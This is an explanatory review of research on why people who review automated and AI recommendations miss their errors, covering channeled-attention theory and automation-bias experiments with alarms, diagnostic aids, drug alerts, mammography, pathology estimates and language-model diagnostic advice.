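The paper illustrates this with a ride-hailing firm. Many customers focus on the dollars in a price and neglect the cents, so demand drops abruptly between $14.99 and $15.00. The firm does not know this and uses a pricing algorithm that assumes demand changes smoothly.

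The paper gives no figures for the example, so the following numbers are invented. Customers ignore the cents completely, so the firm sells 1,000 rides a day at any price from $14.00 to $14.99 and 900 at any price from $15.00 to $15.99. Each ride costs the firm $5.50 to provide. The algorithm draws a straight line through the middle of these steps, which gives an estimated demand of 2,450 − 100 × price.

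| | $14.99 | $15.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per day, algorithm's estimate | 951 | 950 |
| Rides per day, actual | 1,000 | 900 |
| Daily profit, algorithm's estimate | $9,025 | $9,025 |
| Daily profit, actual | $9,490 | $8,550 |

The algorithm recommends $15.00 because profit on its demand line is highest at that price, although $14.99 would be almost as good. At $15.00, the firm earns $940 a day less than it could, a shortfall of about a tenth. A manager who also assumes that demand is smooth, and who only applies the recommended price, might never notice. A manager who set prices by hand would compare sales at different prices, and might see that they are about 50 above the line at $14.99 and about 50 below it at $15.00.

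Other duties could also expose the problem. An accountant who has to reconcile the algorithm's predicted profit of $9,025 a day with the firm's actual profit of $8,550 will find a gap. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues make a similar point about a bagel seller whom the economist Steven Levitt studied. A seller who keeps accurate accounts will discover a mistake about how many bagels customers buy at the current price, but may never discover a mistake about how many they would buy at another price. The real seller, himself an economist, baked sensible quantities but persistently set the wrong prices, as Levitt showed from the seller's own data.

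Giving the person a complete archive of everything that has happened, which she can consult before each decision, does not change whether an error is stable (Proposition 6, second part). According to her own model, her previous way of attending was already sufficient, so she has no reason to open the archive or to look up anything in it that she was not already using.

This result assumes that she could already recall any past event she thought useful. The paper also considers people who know their memories are imperfect. For them, an archive can make discovery less likely, because someone who cannot look things up later has to take note of them now in case they matter, and so notices more. In the claims office, a searchable log of every past denial would not expose the yen fault unless someone thought to search it by country.

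### Costly errors and rational inattention

Rational inattention, the standard economic theory of attention, is more reassuring. In this theory, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, people weigh the effort of attending to something against the benefit, and they judge the benefit correctly. They overlook something only when the loss from ignoring it is too small to justify the effort of noticing it, so they should notice a large, repeated loss.

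Proposition 5 of the channeled-attention theory shows that this protection can fail. For any misspecified model of the kind the paper studies, there is some situation in which the error is both stable and harmful, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. In the situation the proof constructs, a person must choose between two policies, and switching later carries a heavy penalty. The first policy is better under every possibility she considers, but the second is better in reality. She chooses the first policy at the start and sees nothing more to learn. The size of her loss has no effect on her attention, because under her model there is no loss.

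If someone paid a reviewer to recite the full history accurately every day, she would have to notice everything in it. She would then discover the mistake in her model, even if it had never led her to a bad decision, as long as the model did not treat any real event as impossible.

Both results show that an error's cost is an unreliable guide to whether it will survive review, but they do not imply that costly errors usually survive. Under the rule for cross-checks given earlier, a reviewer whose model rules out errors in clean invoices will not check them, however large the loss. If a manager warns the clerks that wrongful denials are ruining the company, they may respond only by reading more blurred scans.

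### Fresh eyes

If experienced people can fail to see a mistake because they know too much, a newcomer may be able to find it. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues derive this as a corollary. An insider holds the model m. An outsider considers m too, but also considers an alternative, m′, that the insider correctly knows to be false. The outsider's model is

m″ = (1 − α)m + αm′

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Neither person's model includes the truth. If the outsider noticed everything, she would eventually rule out m′ and be left with the insider's beliefs, so on an ordinary account of learning her extra uncertainty would make no lasting difference. With channeled attention it can. Any way of attending that keeps the error stable for the outsider also keeps it stable for the insider, but not the other way round. The outsider has to look at data to find out whether m′ is true, and those data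 may show that m is false as well.

In the paper's shopkeeper example, the seller knows that demand is low but wrongly believes that low demand calls for a low price. A consultant shares the wrong belief but does not know whether demand is low. She goes through the sales records to find out, and sees that they do not match what either of them expected. In the claims office, a new clerk might wonder whether the system is too strict with foreign claims in general. The older clerks know that it is not, so they have no reason to check. The new clerk goes through the foreign claims country by country, and the Japanese ones stand out.

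This argument supports bringing in outsiders only if they investigate. Proposition 6 applies to them too, so a new clerk who can simply approve recommendations, and believes that doing so is the best policy, has no more reason to investigate than anyone else.

### Evidence from farmers and laboratories

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, found a failure of this kind among seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers cut seaweed into pieces, called pods, and tie them to lines in shallow water. They had done this for an average of 18 years. Almost all of the 489 farmers surveyed could say how far apart their lines were, but 86% could not say how large their pods were.

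The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one version, a farmer cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. The median farmer could have earned an estimated 7% more by consistently using the best of these sizes instead of his average size. In the other version, which tested a wider range of sizes, the estimated gain was 38%. Both gains are projections from the trials, not measured earnings. The farmers did much better on the distance between pods, which they paid attention to. They usually planted pods about 15 cm apart, and for 80% of them this was the better of the two distances tested.

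The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they had access to all the raw results. In the next survey, their methods had not changed significantly compared with those of farmers outside the trials. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot, arranged by pod size, and talked him through it. After that, the share who reported changing a technique was about 16 percentage points higher than the control group's trend would predict. Pods averaged 106 grams at the start and became about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group.

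This pattern fits the second part of Proposition 6, since farmers changed little after seeing raw records and more after seeing a summary organized around the factor they had neglected. But the effect on pod size was small, and it was statistically significant only at the 10% level in one analysis and not significant in another. The table also identified the best size for each farmer, so some may have been following advice rather than noticing a pattern. However, only about 10% of the farmers had said they would change their methods if the government or a charity recommended it.

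Hanna and colleagues explain their results with a slightly different theory, based on Schwartzstein's selective attention. In it, a farmer thinks pod size might matter, but tracking it takes effort. If he thinks it's unlikely enough to matter, he cuts pods of varying sizes without recording the sizes, so he doesn't learn from his own data, which would correct him. In this theory too, his possible losses are unlimited, even if tracking pod size takes little effort.

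In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested in a laboratory whether a wrong initial model prevents people from learning. They used a well-known problem in which 15 of 100 projects are successes and a test of each project is right 80% of the time. If the test is positive, the probability of success is 0.12/0.29, or 41%, but many people answer 80% because they forget how rare successes are. The researchers gave the 15% and 80% figures to one group of 64 students and withheld them from another. Both groups then estimated the probability over 200 rounds and saw after each round whether the project had succeeded.

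The students who had the figures ended further from the truth, with an average estimate of 54% after a positive test, compared with 46% for the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the students who had begun with the standard wrong answer. Variations on the experiment point to two causes:

- **Confidence.** When the researchers told students after the first round that their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones, the average estimate fell to 43%.
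- **Attention.** When students could fix their answers for all remaining rounds, only half of those with the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds of results. Among those without the figures, 94% did.

A running table of past results brought the averages to 44% with the figures and 41% without them, so arranging the data helped here, as it had with the farmers. The researchers estimated that confidence and inattention contributed about equally to the original gap.

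These results support the claim that accurate information can discourage people from learning. They also show that the permanent errors the theory predicts are an extreme case. The students who had the figures did learn something, since their average estimate had started at 64%, and only 13% of them gave the standard wrong answers in both the first and last rounds. But they found out the truth after every round, which reviewers of AI recommendations seldom do.

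In both experiments people could see the data they neglected. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied what happens when some of the data are hidden. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, plus others if fewer than three agreed, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

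In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. But both hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate was 110. Their average answer was 119. A control group, which saw the number 70 in place of each hidden number, gave 110 on average. Across all the tasks, people tended either to correct fully for the hidden numbers or to ignore them.

Feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce participants' neglect of the hidden numbers, and harder arithmetic increased it. An on-screen reminder to think about those numbers cut the neglect by about half. This suggests that many participants had not thought of the hidden numbers but could allow for them once reminded. A reviewer who sees only a system's alerts has a similarly selected sample. The experiment does not test whether a person's own mistaken model steers their search, because participants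 had no way to look up the hidden numbers.

### Do the assumptions fit reviewers?

The theory's strongest assumption is that the person gives the truth a probability of exactly zero. If she gave it even a tiny probability, she would eventually discover her mistake, because the theory also assumes that attention takes almost no effort. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a probability of exactly zero looks fragile, but defend it as a simple way to describe beliefs that survive when attention takes a little effort.

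Checking takes real reviewers more time, so they may skip it without being completely certain that there is no error. Suppose the clerk thinks an invoice that looks clean has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and opening a file takes six minutes. Opening it is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth at least 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. In practice, this clerk behaves like one who thinks an error is impossible. But the calculation leaves out the chance that a single file could expose the fault in every other claim from Japan, so the first check may be worth far more than the clerk thinks.

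The theory also assumes that the person can see how every option would have turned out, including the ones she did not choose. This makes errors easier to notice than in the claims office, where a wrong denial may never be discovered, so an error that persists in the theory should persist at least as easily in the claims office.

Channeled attention explains why people ignore data they have. In output-only review, some of the data are missing, so a clerk who cannot see the file might not find the error even with full attention. The theory still applies to the recommendations, because a clerk who thinks country is irrelevant will not ask for a table of denials by country.

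The first part of Proposition 6 also assumes that the algorithm does what the person herself believes is best, so she shares its mistake. Reviewers do not share many of the errors AI systems make. A clerk who would have paid a claim has a reason to query a recommendation to deny it, and the proposition does not imply that she will miss the error. This is a reason to choose reviewers who tend to miss different things than the system does.

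The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who doesn't share the particular mistake but is certain that the AI is the better judge of every claim. Such a clerk has never formed a view about yen, but believes that accepting every recommendation is the best policy, and so only needs to notice that each one has been accepted. The clerk who was right on 70% of claims, compared with the AI's 90%, had good statistical grounds for that policy. A clerk who doubts whether the AI is still 90% accurate has a reason to track its accuracy, and may find the fault while doing so.

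The theory also allows people to ignore things that would be hard to miss in practice. The clerk might notice a denial for a bill of nine million euros even without ever having thought about currency. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reply that a single striking event is rarely enough to overturn a model, which is plausible for a gradual drift in accuracy but less so for such a bill. The opposite can also happen, when people look directly at data without taking it in.

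No one appears to have tested the theory directly on people who review AI recommendations. A direct test would have to give reviewers a wrong belief about where an AI fails, let them choose which cases to cross-check, and record whether they discovered that the belief was wrong. Two related experiments cover parts of this.

PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* describes a study of an algorithm that selected what people saw but did not recommend any decision. Participants learned about imaginary aliens from examples the algorithm had picked to attract their clicks. They looked at fewer features than participants who learned without personalization, and tended to ignore the features the algorithm did not favour.

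*Human Learning about AI* (2024) concerns people's beliefs about where an AI fails. Participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on mathematics tasks, in a setting where its performance was unrelated to how hard the tasks were for humans. They still relied heavily on human difficulty, and their mistaken beliefs persisted after they had seen many results. A reviewer with such beliefs would cross-check the AI's answers to questions that people find hard and accept its answers to easy ones, even though it was just as likely to be wrong on those in this setting.

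## Experiments that give or withhold the underlying data

Researchers can measure what access to the underlying data adds by having people do the same reviewing task with and without it. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments of this kind with 256 students.

The students worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. About six containers a minute went through an automatic quality check, which showed a green light for containers it classed as good and a red light for those it classed as faulty. A red light amounted to a recommendation to rework the container. Students had five seconds to click "rework" or let the container pass, and meanwhile they did sums to order chemicals. They gained two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, whether a missed fault or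 a false alarm. They gained 1.5 points for a correct order.

The automatic check showed a red light for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers kept those rates fixed and varied the share of containers that were faulty from 5% to 81%. As a result, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct, depending on the group.

Before the main experiment, students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then estimated how often the system was right. Their estimates were usually close, and the researchers then showed everyone the true figures. People can evidently learn a system's overall error rate when they get feedback on every case, but the insurance clerk doesn't get that feedback.

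### Alarms that nobody could check

In the first experiment, 56 students saw only the lights and could not tell a false alarm from a genuine one. With equal stakes, the most accurate policy was to answer every alarm if more than half were genuine and none if fewer than half were. The table shows what students did in the second half of the experiment. "Nearly all" means at least 90%.

| Genuine alarms | Students who ignored nearly all | Students who answered some | Students who answered nearly all |
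|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The students in the middle column followed something like probability matching, in which a person who knows that 30% of alarms are genuine answers about 30% of them. Most answered somewhat more than the genuine share. When half the alarms were genuine, they answered 66% on average. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to do nothing during an alarm and hoped to catch some real faults by chance.

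In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported an earlier experiment in which about 90% of participants matched the odds and about 10% responded all-or-nothing. In the three middle groups of the chemical plant experiment, 17 students matched the odds and 17 responded all-or-nothing.

Ignoring alarms after many false ones is known as the cry-wolf effect. Here, ignoring alarms was often sensible, and it left students more time for their orders. In a real plant, where a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm, the same habit would be dangerous.

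The researchers concluded that when operators cannot check alarms and most are genuine, the response might as well be automatic, because operators will answer nearly all of them anyway. If most of the alarms are false but a miss would be disastrous, they concluded that operators should be required to respond every time, as airline pilots are for collision warnings.

### The same alarms with a chance to check

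In the second experiment, 80 other students could click "check" to see a heat image of the container, which always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students for whom only 10% or 30% of alarms were genuine, two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block, and none ignored 90%. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one where 90% of alarms were genuine. The next table compares the share of alarms students handled correctly with the highest share anyone could expect using the lights alone.

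| Genuine alarms | Best possible without the data | Achieved with access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | between 87% and 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

In the last group, students did slightly worse than if they had responded to every alarm without checking it. Checking always gave the right answer, and nine in ten unchecked alarms were genuine, so the students must have done worse because they ignored some alarms.

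That group also caught fewer of the system's errors. Four or five of its 16 students answered nearly every alarm without checking, and the others did so for between 23% and 82% of alarms. False alarms looked the same as genuine ones until a student checked, so a student who answered 82% of alarms without checking would be expected to detect at most about 18% of the false ones. Access to the data helped most where errors were common, and a reliable system's rare errors often went undetected. The models in which checking takes time or effort predict this pattern.

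The students with the least reliable alarms, however, checked more than they should have according to those models. The researchers had expected few checks in both extreme groups, because an alarm that is 10% likely to be genuine is as uncertain as one that is 90% likely. Yet students in the 10% group checked almost every alarm. In a block of 100 containers they saw about 42 alarms, of which about four were genuine. Checking all of them instead of ignoring them would correct four wrong decisions, a gain of 16 points. But students in the groups where at most 50% of alarms were genuine completed about 14 fewer orders per block than their counterparts in the first experiment, a loss of 21 points. By this rough calculation, checking lost slightly more points than it gained.

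The story of a chemical plant may have made a missed fault feel worse than a false alarm, although the points for each were equal. Manzey and colleagues also suggest a more general explanation, that people mind an error less when they made it by following an automated cue than by ignoring one. If that explanation is right, reviewers would lean towards accepting AI recommendations even when wrongly accepting one is as serious as wrongly rejecting one.

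The psychologist James Bliss had found a similar effect of access in a 2003 review of his own alarm studies. According to Manzey and colleagues, between 0% and 12% of participants responded to every alarm or to none when they could check the alarms, and up to 52% did when they could not. His studies covered only systems in which 50% to 75% of alarms were genuine.

Both comparisons are between separate studies rather than randomly assigned groups. The students who could check could also earn a bonus of up to €15, compared with €8 for the others. The difference in behaviour is still large and appears in both sets of studies.

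### Costlier checks and busier reviewers

The third experiment made checking slower. Its 60 students had to look up two readings for each container, which took about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less than students in the second experiment, but the pattern across groups was the same, and only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

The fourth experiment returned to the eight-second check and gave another 60 students a third task, opening and closing valves to replace coolant. Students answered most alarms without checking when 70% were genuine, and ignored most of them when 10% were. Three of the 12 students in the 10% group ignored more than 90% of alarms. The extra work partly undid the effect of giving people the data. In principle, a slower check and a heavier workload both make checking more burdensome, but the students reacted much more strongly to the workload.

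Students made an omission error when they accepted a green light that hid a faulty container. In the second experiment, they almost never checked green lights that were right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of those that were right 93% of the time. Students who also had the third task checked only about 9% of the 93% lights. In another group with the third task, 28% of green lights hid a faulty container, and students checked only about 30% of all green lights. They could not know which ones to check, so roughly 70% of the faults behind green lights would have got through.

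### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft

In these alarm experiments, a check always showed whether the alarm was right. Checking is harder when the data have to be interpreted, as with a claim file or a set of sensor readings. Manzey's laboratory in Berlin studied this harder kind of checking with a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which participants supervise a spacecraft's life-support system, which regulates oxygen, pressure and other conditions. When a part fails, an automated aid diagnoses the fault, and the participant decides which repair to order.

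Participants can check the diagnosis against the underlying data by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs. Each stays visible for ten seconds after a click. Every fault produces its own pattern of readings. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, but for the hardest ones participants must also adjust the system and watch what happens.

The researchers used clicks to measure how thoroughly each participant verified a diagnosis. For each fault, they worked out which readings a careful person would need and calculated the share of those readings the participant had opened before ordering the repair. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid named the wrong fault.

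Many engineering students followed a diagnostic aid even though they had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% did so in one earlier study and 75% in another. The higher figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which gives it as 74%, based on only 23 participants. The samples are too small and the results too different for either figure to serve as a general rate.

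The 2012 paper also describes a new experiment that shows the effect of wrong advice more clearly. The researchers randomly assigned 42 students to work with an aid and 14 without one. The aid made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The readings were therefore sufficient to diagnose it, and most of the students who went wrong would probably have been right without the aid. The aid clearly helped with the other faults. Students with the aid ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for those without it.

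The researchers also varied how much the aid did. For some students it only named the fault, for others it listed the steps to take, and for a third group it carried out those steps once the student approved. In each group, between 36% and 50% of students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

### Three routes to the same mistake

Someone who follows an aid's wrong diagnosis may have skipped some of the checks, or may have seen the contradictory readings and decided to believe the aid. They may also have opened every necessary reading without taking in what it showed, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing".

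Researchers can use click records to identify the people who skipped checks, but not to tell the other two groups apart. In another experiment, with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not checked fully | Had opened every necessary reading |
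|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | about 80% of them | about 20% of them |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Of the five students in the bottom right cell, only one could report the contradictory readings correctly, and he gave no clear reason for following the aid. The other four misremembered the readings they had opened. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much too low. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall every reading they had checked.

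Timing data from the first experiment support this. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something did not fit. Those who missed it kept their usual pace.

Some students may still have noticed the low nitrogen flow, explained it away, and later remembered it as normal. The researchers think this unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings contradicted the diagnosis. But the evidence for whether students discounted the readings or didn't see them comes from the answers of five people. There is much stronger evidence that people can open the data without using them, since 16 of the 29 students who followed the aid in these two experiments had every necessary reading in front of them.

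This matters for organisations that monitor reviewers through access logs. A log would show that those 16 students had done their checks in full.

### What people learn from a failure

Students who had already seen the aid make a mistake were less likely to follow a later one. In the experiment with 88 students, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before its final error made no significant difference.

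In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as it then made correct diagnoses, but they checked thoroughly throughout. A reviewer's stated trust may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check.

The lesson people learn can be narrow, however. Bahner and colleagues warned all their participants that the aid might fail, and during training they also exposed half of them to two faults that the aid did not announce. In the main session, the aid failed to announce a fault. Of those who had only been warned, 80% missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. At the second unannounced fault, the two groups missed it at similar rates, 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned from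 a single real failure what they had not learned from the warning.

But when the aid later reported a fault but named the wrong one, both groups followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often. Learning to look for faults that the aid missed had not made participants more suspicious of the faults it reported. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no fault.

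A clerk who has caught the claims system overlooking a forged invoice may therefore start looking for forgeries but still approve mistaken denials. The theory of channeled attention predicts this, because people look where they have learned that something can go wrong, although neither study measured what participants believed. Exposure to failures considerably reduced automation bias for the kind of failure that people had met, which qualifies the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent it.

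### Drug alerts and the reference book

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree to enter prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that would be harmful to that patient, and students were supposed to leave it out. They could open a standard drug reference at any time with one click.

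The software gave no alerts for some patients. For others it correctly warned about the harmful medicine, and for the rest it did not flag the harmful medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if it contradicted an alert.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
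|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the harmful medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the harmful prescriptions. When the alerts were wrong, students noticed the harmful medicine 22% of the time, compared with 51% when they had no alerts. They also followed 64% of the false warnings. Both omission errors (missing a harmful medicine) and commission errors (following a false warning) became more common with the faulty software, although students had the same means of avoiding them.

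Two years later, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, examined records of which reference pages these students had opened. They excluded three of the nine patients because the software had interrupted students while they were reading about those cases. Students opened at least one page for 65% of the remaining cases, and 11 of the 120 students never opened any. When students consulted the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it if there were no alerts, 27% if the alerts were wrong and 18% if the alerts were correct.

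Fewer students looked up the harmful medicine when the alert system was running but had not flagged it than when there was no alert system. The busy students made the same kind of omission with green lights, but these students had no second task to distract them.

Students who did not open the relevant page made more errors, but some who opened it also made errors. Of those who looked up a medicine after a false warning, 45.9% still withheld it, although the page contradicted the warning. Lyell and colleagues interpret this as looking without seeing. Some students may simply have had difficulty applying the reference to the patient, since most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Even without alerts, 35% missed a harmful medicine despite having opened its page, compared with 46% when the alerts were wrong. More careful students may also have been more likely both to open the page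 and to avoid errors, which could partly explain the link between the two. The evidence for the effect of the alerts is stronger, because every student worked under all three conditions.

### How far these results apply

All the participants were students, and the spacecraft simulation compressed months or years of operator experience into hours. Professionals would interpret the data better, though earlier research has found automation bias in experts too. In most of the experiments, each person also received wrong advice only once or a few times, so the rates are imprecise.

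The tasks left out much of what makes review difficult. Reworking a container took one click, while responding to a real alarm can take a lot of work, so the students may have complied more readily than operators would. The heat image also removed all doubt, and Manzey and colleagues say it is unknown how much doubt a check must remove before people will bother with it.

A further weakness of the wider literature is that few of the studies reviewed in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reported whether people with an automated aid made significantly more errors than a control group without one. The prescribing experiment made this comparison, as did the spacecraft experiment, whose control group was 14 unaided students. The review also found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically when they were making a diagnosis that was complicated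 to verify. Freeing reviewers from other duties may therefore not be enough if the files are hard to check.

None of these systems was a language model. The chemical plant had a coloured light, the spacecraft aid displayed a diagnosis, and the prescribing software showed a short warning. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong recommendation and answer questions about it. This might lead reviewers to open the data less often, or it might help them find the relevant part. The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues cannot show which happens, because every participant could replay the recordings and the effect of access therefore could not be measured.

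The experiments also provide little evidence about model-level errors. The alarms erred at random, at a rate the students already knew, and the spacecraft aid's mistakes were isolated events. No participant could discover that a system was failing on one kind of case, as the claims system does with invoices in yen.

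## Experiments with wrong AI advice when the data are in full view

A radiologist who reads a mammogram next to an AI's suggestion can see the evidence and is trained to interpret it. If access to the data were enough, such reviewers should catch most of the AI's errors. Several recent experiments tested this by giving people, most of them professionals, wrong AI advice on cases they could judge for themselves.

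### Mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
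|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists miscategorized more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. This group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal.

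Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions without looking at a mammogram would have been right 70% of the time. The table implies that the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The first two groups rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and accepted many of the wrong ones.

The experiment had no unaided condition, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to classify.

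*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on a commercial AI's real errors. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked something as suspicious in another 14. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

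The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those cases when working alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers would have recalled for further tests without the AI. With it, only two would have, although the AI had marked three areas on her images. The AI gave those marks low scores, from 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

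A shift in the readers' criterion towards recalling fewer women, with no change in sensitivity (d′), would also explain both changes. The eye-tracking results do not show which explanation is correct. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small change compared with the fall in detection.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately overall. This viewing pattern would be harmful when the cancer is in an area the AI has not marked.

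### Tumour cells and written cases

Pathologists often have to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because genetic tests need a minimum share to work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI was a working system that made substantial errors on about half the images. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

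The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common test. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone was right after seeing a correct estimate. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

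Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, and no control group repeated the task without advice.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in the timed assessments and 19 in the untimed ones. But they were an average of 28 percentage points from the truth under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. They did find that experts moved significantly further towards the AI's estimate when time was short. More experienced participants moved less.

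Qazi and colleagues (2025) found the largest effects of wrong advice from a language model in their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

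Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 85% on average for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those who received the errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for first-choice diagnosis.

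These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on reasoning and about 37 points on first-choice diagnoses in those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so part of that loss comes from the absence of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice.

### Cadets and the public

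*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then heard the opinion of an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

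In the easier trials with an AI, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. Judging by the counts, these percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. Among trials with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

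Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. This information made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed theirs. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group, so some of this behaviour may be deference to advice in general.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

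### Why the rates differ so much

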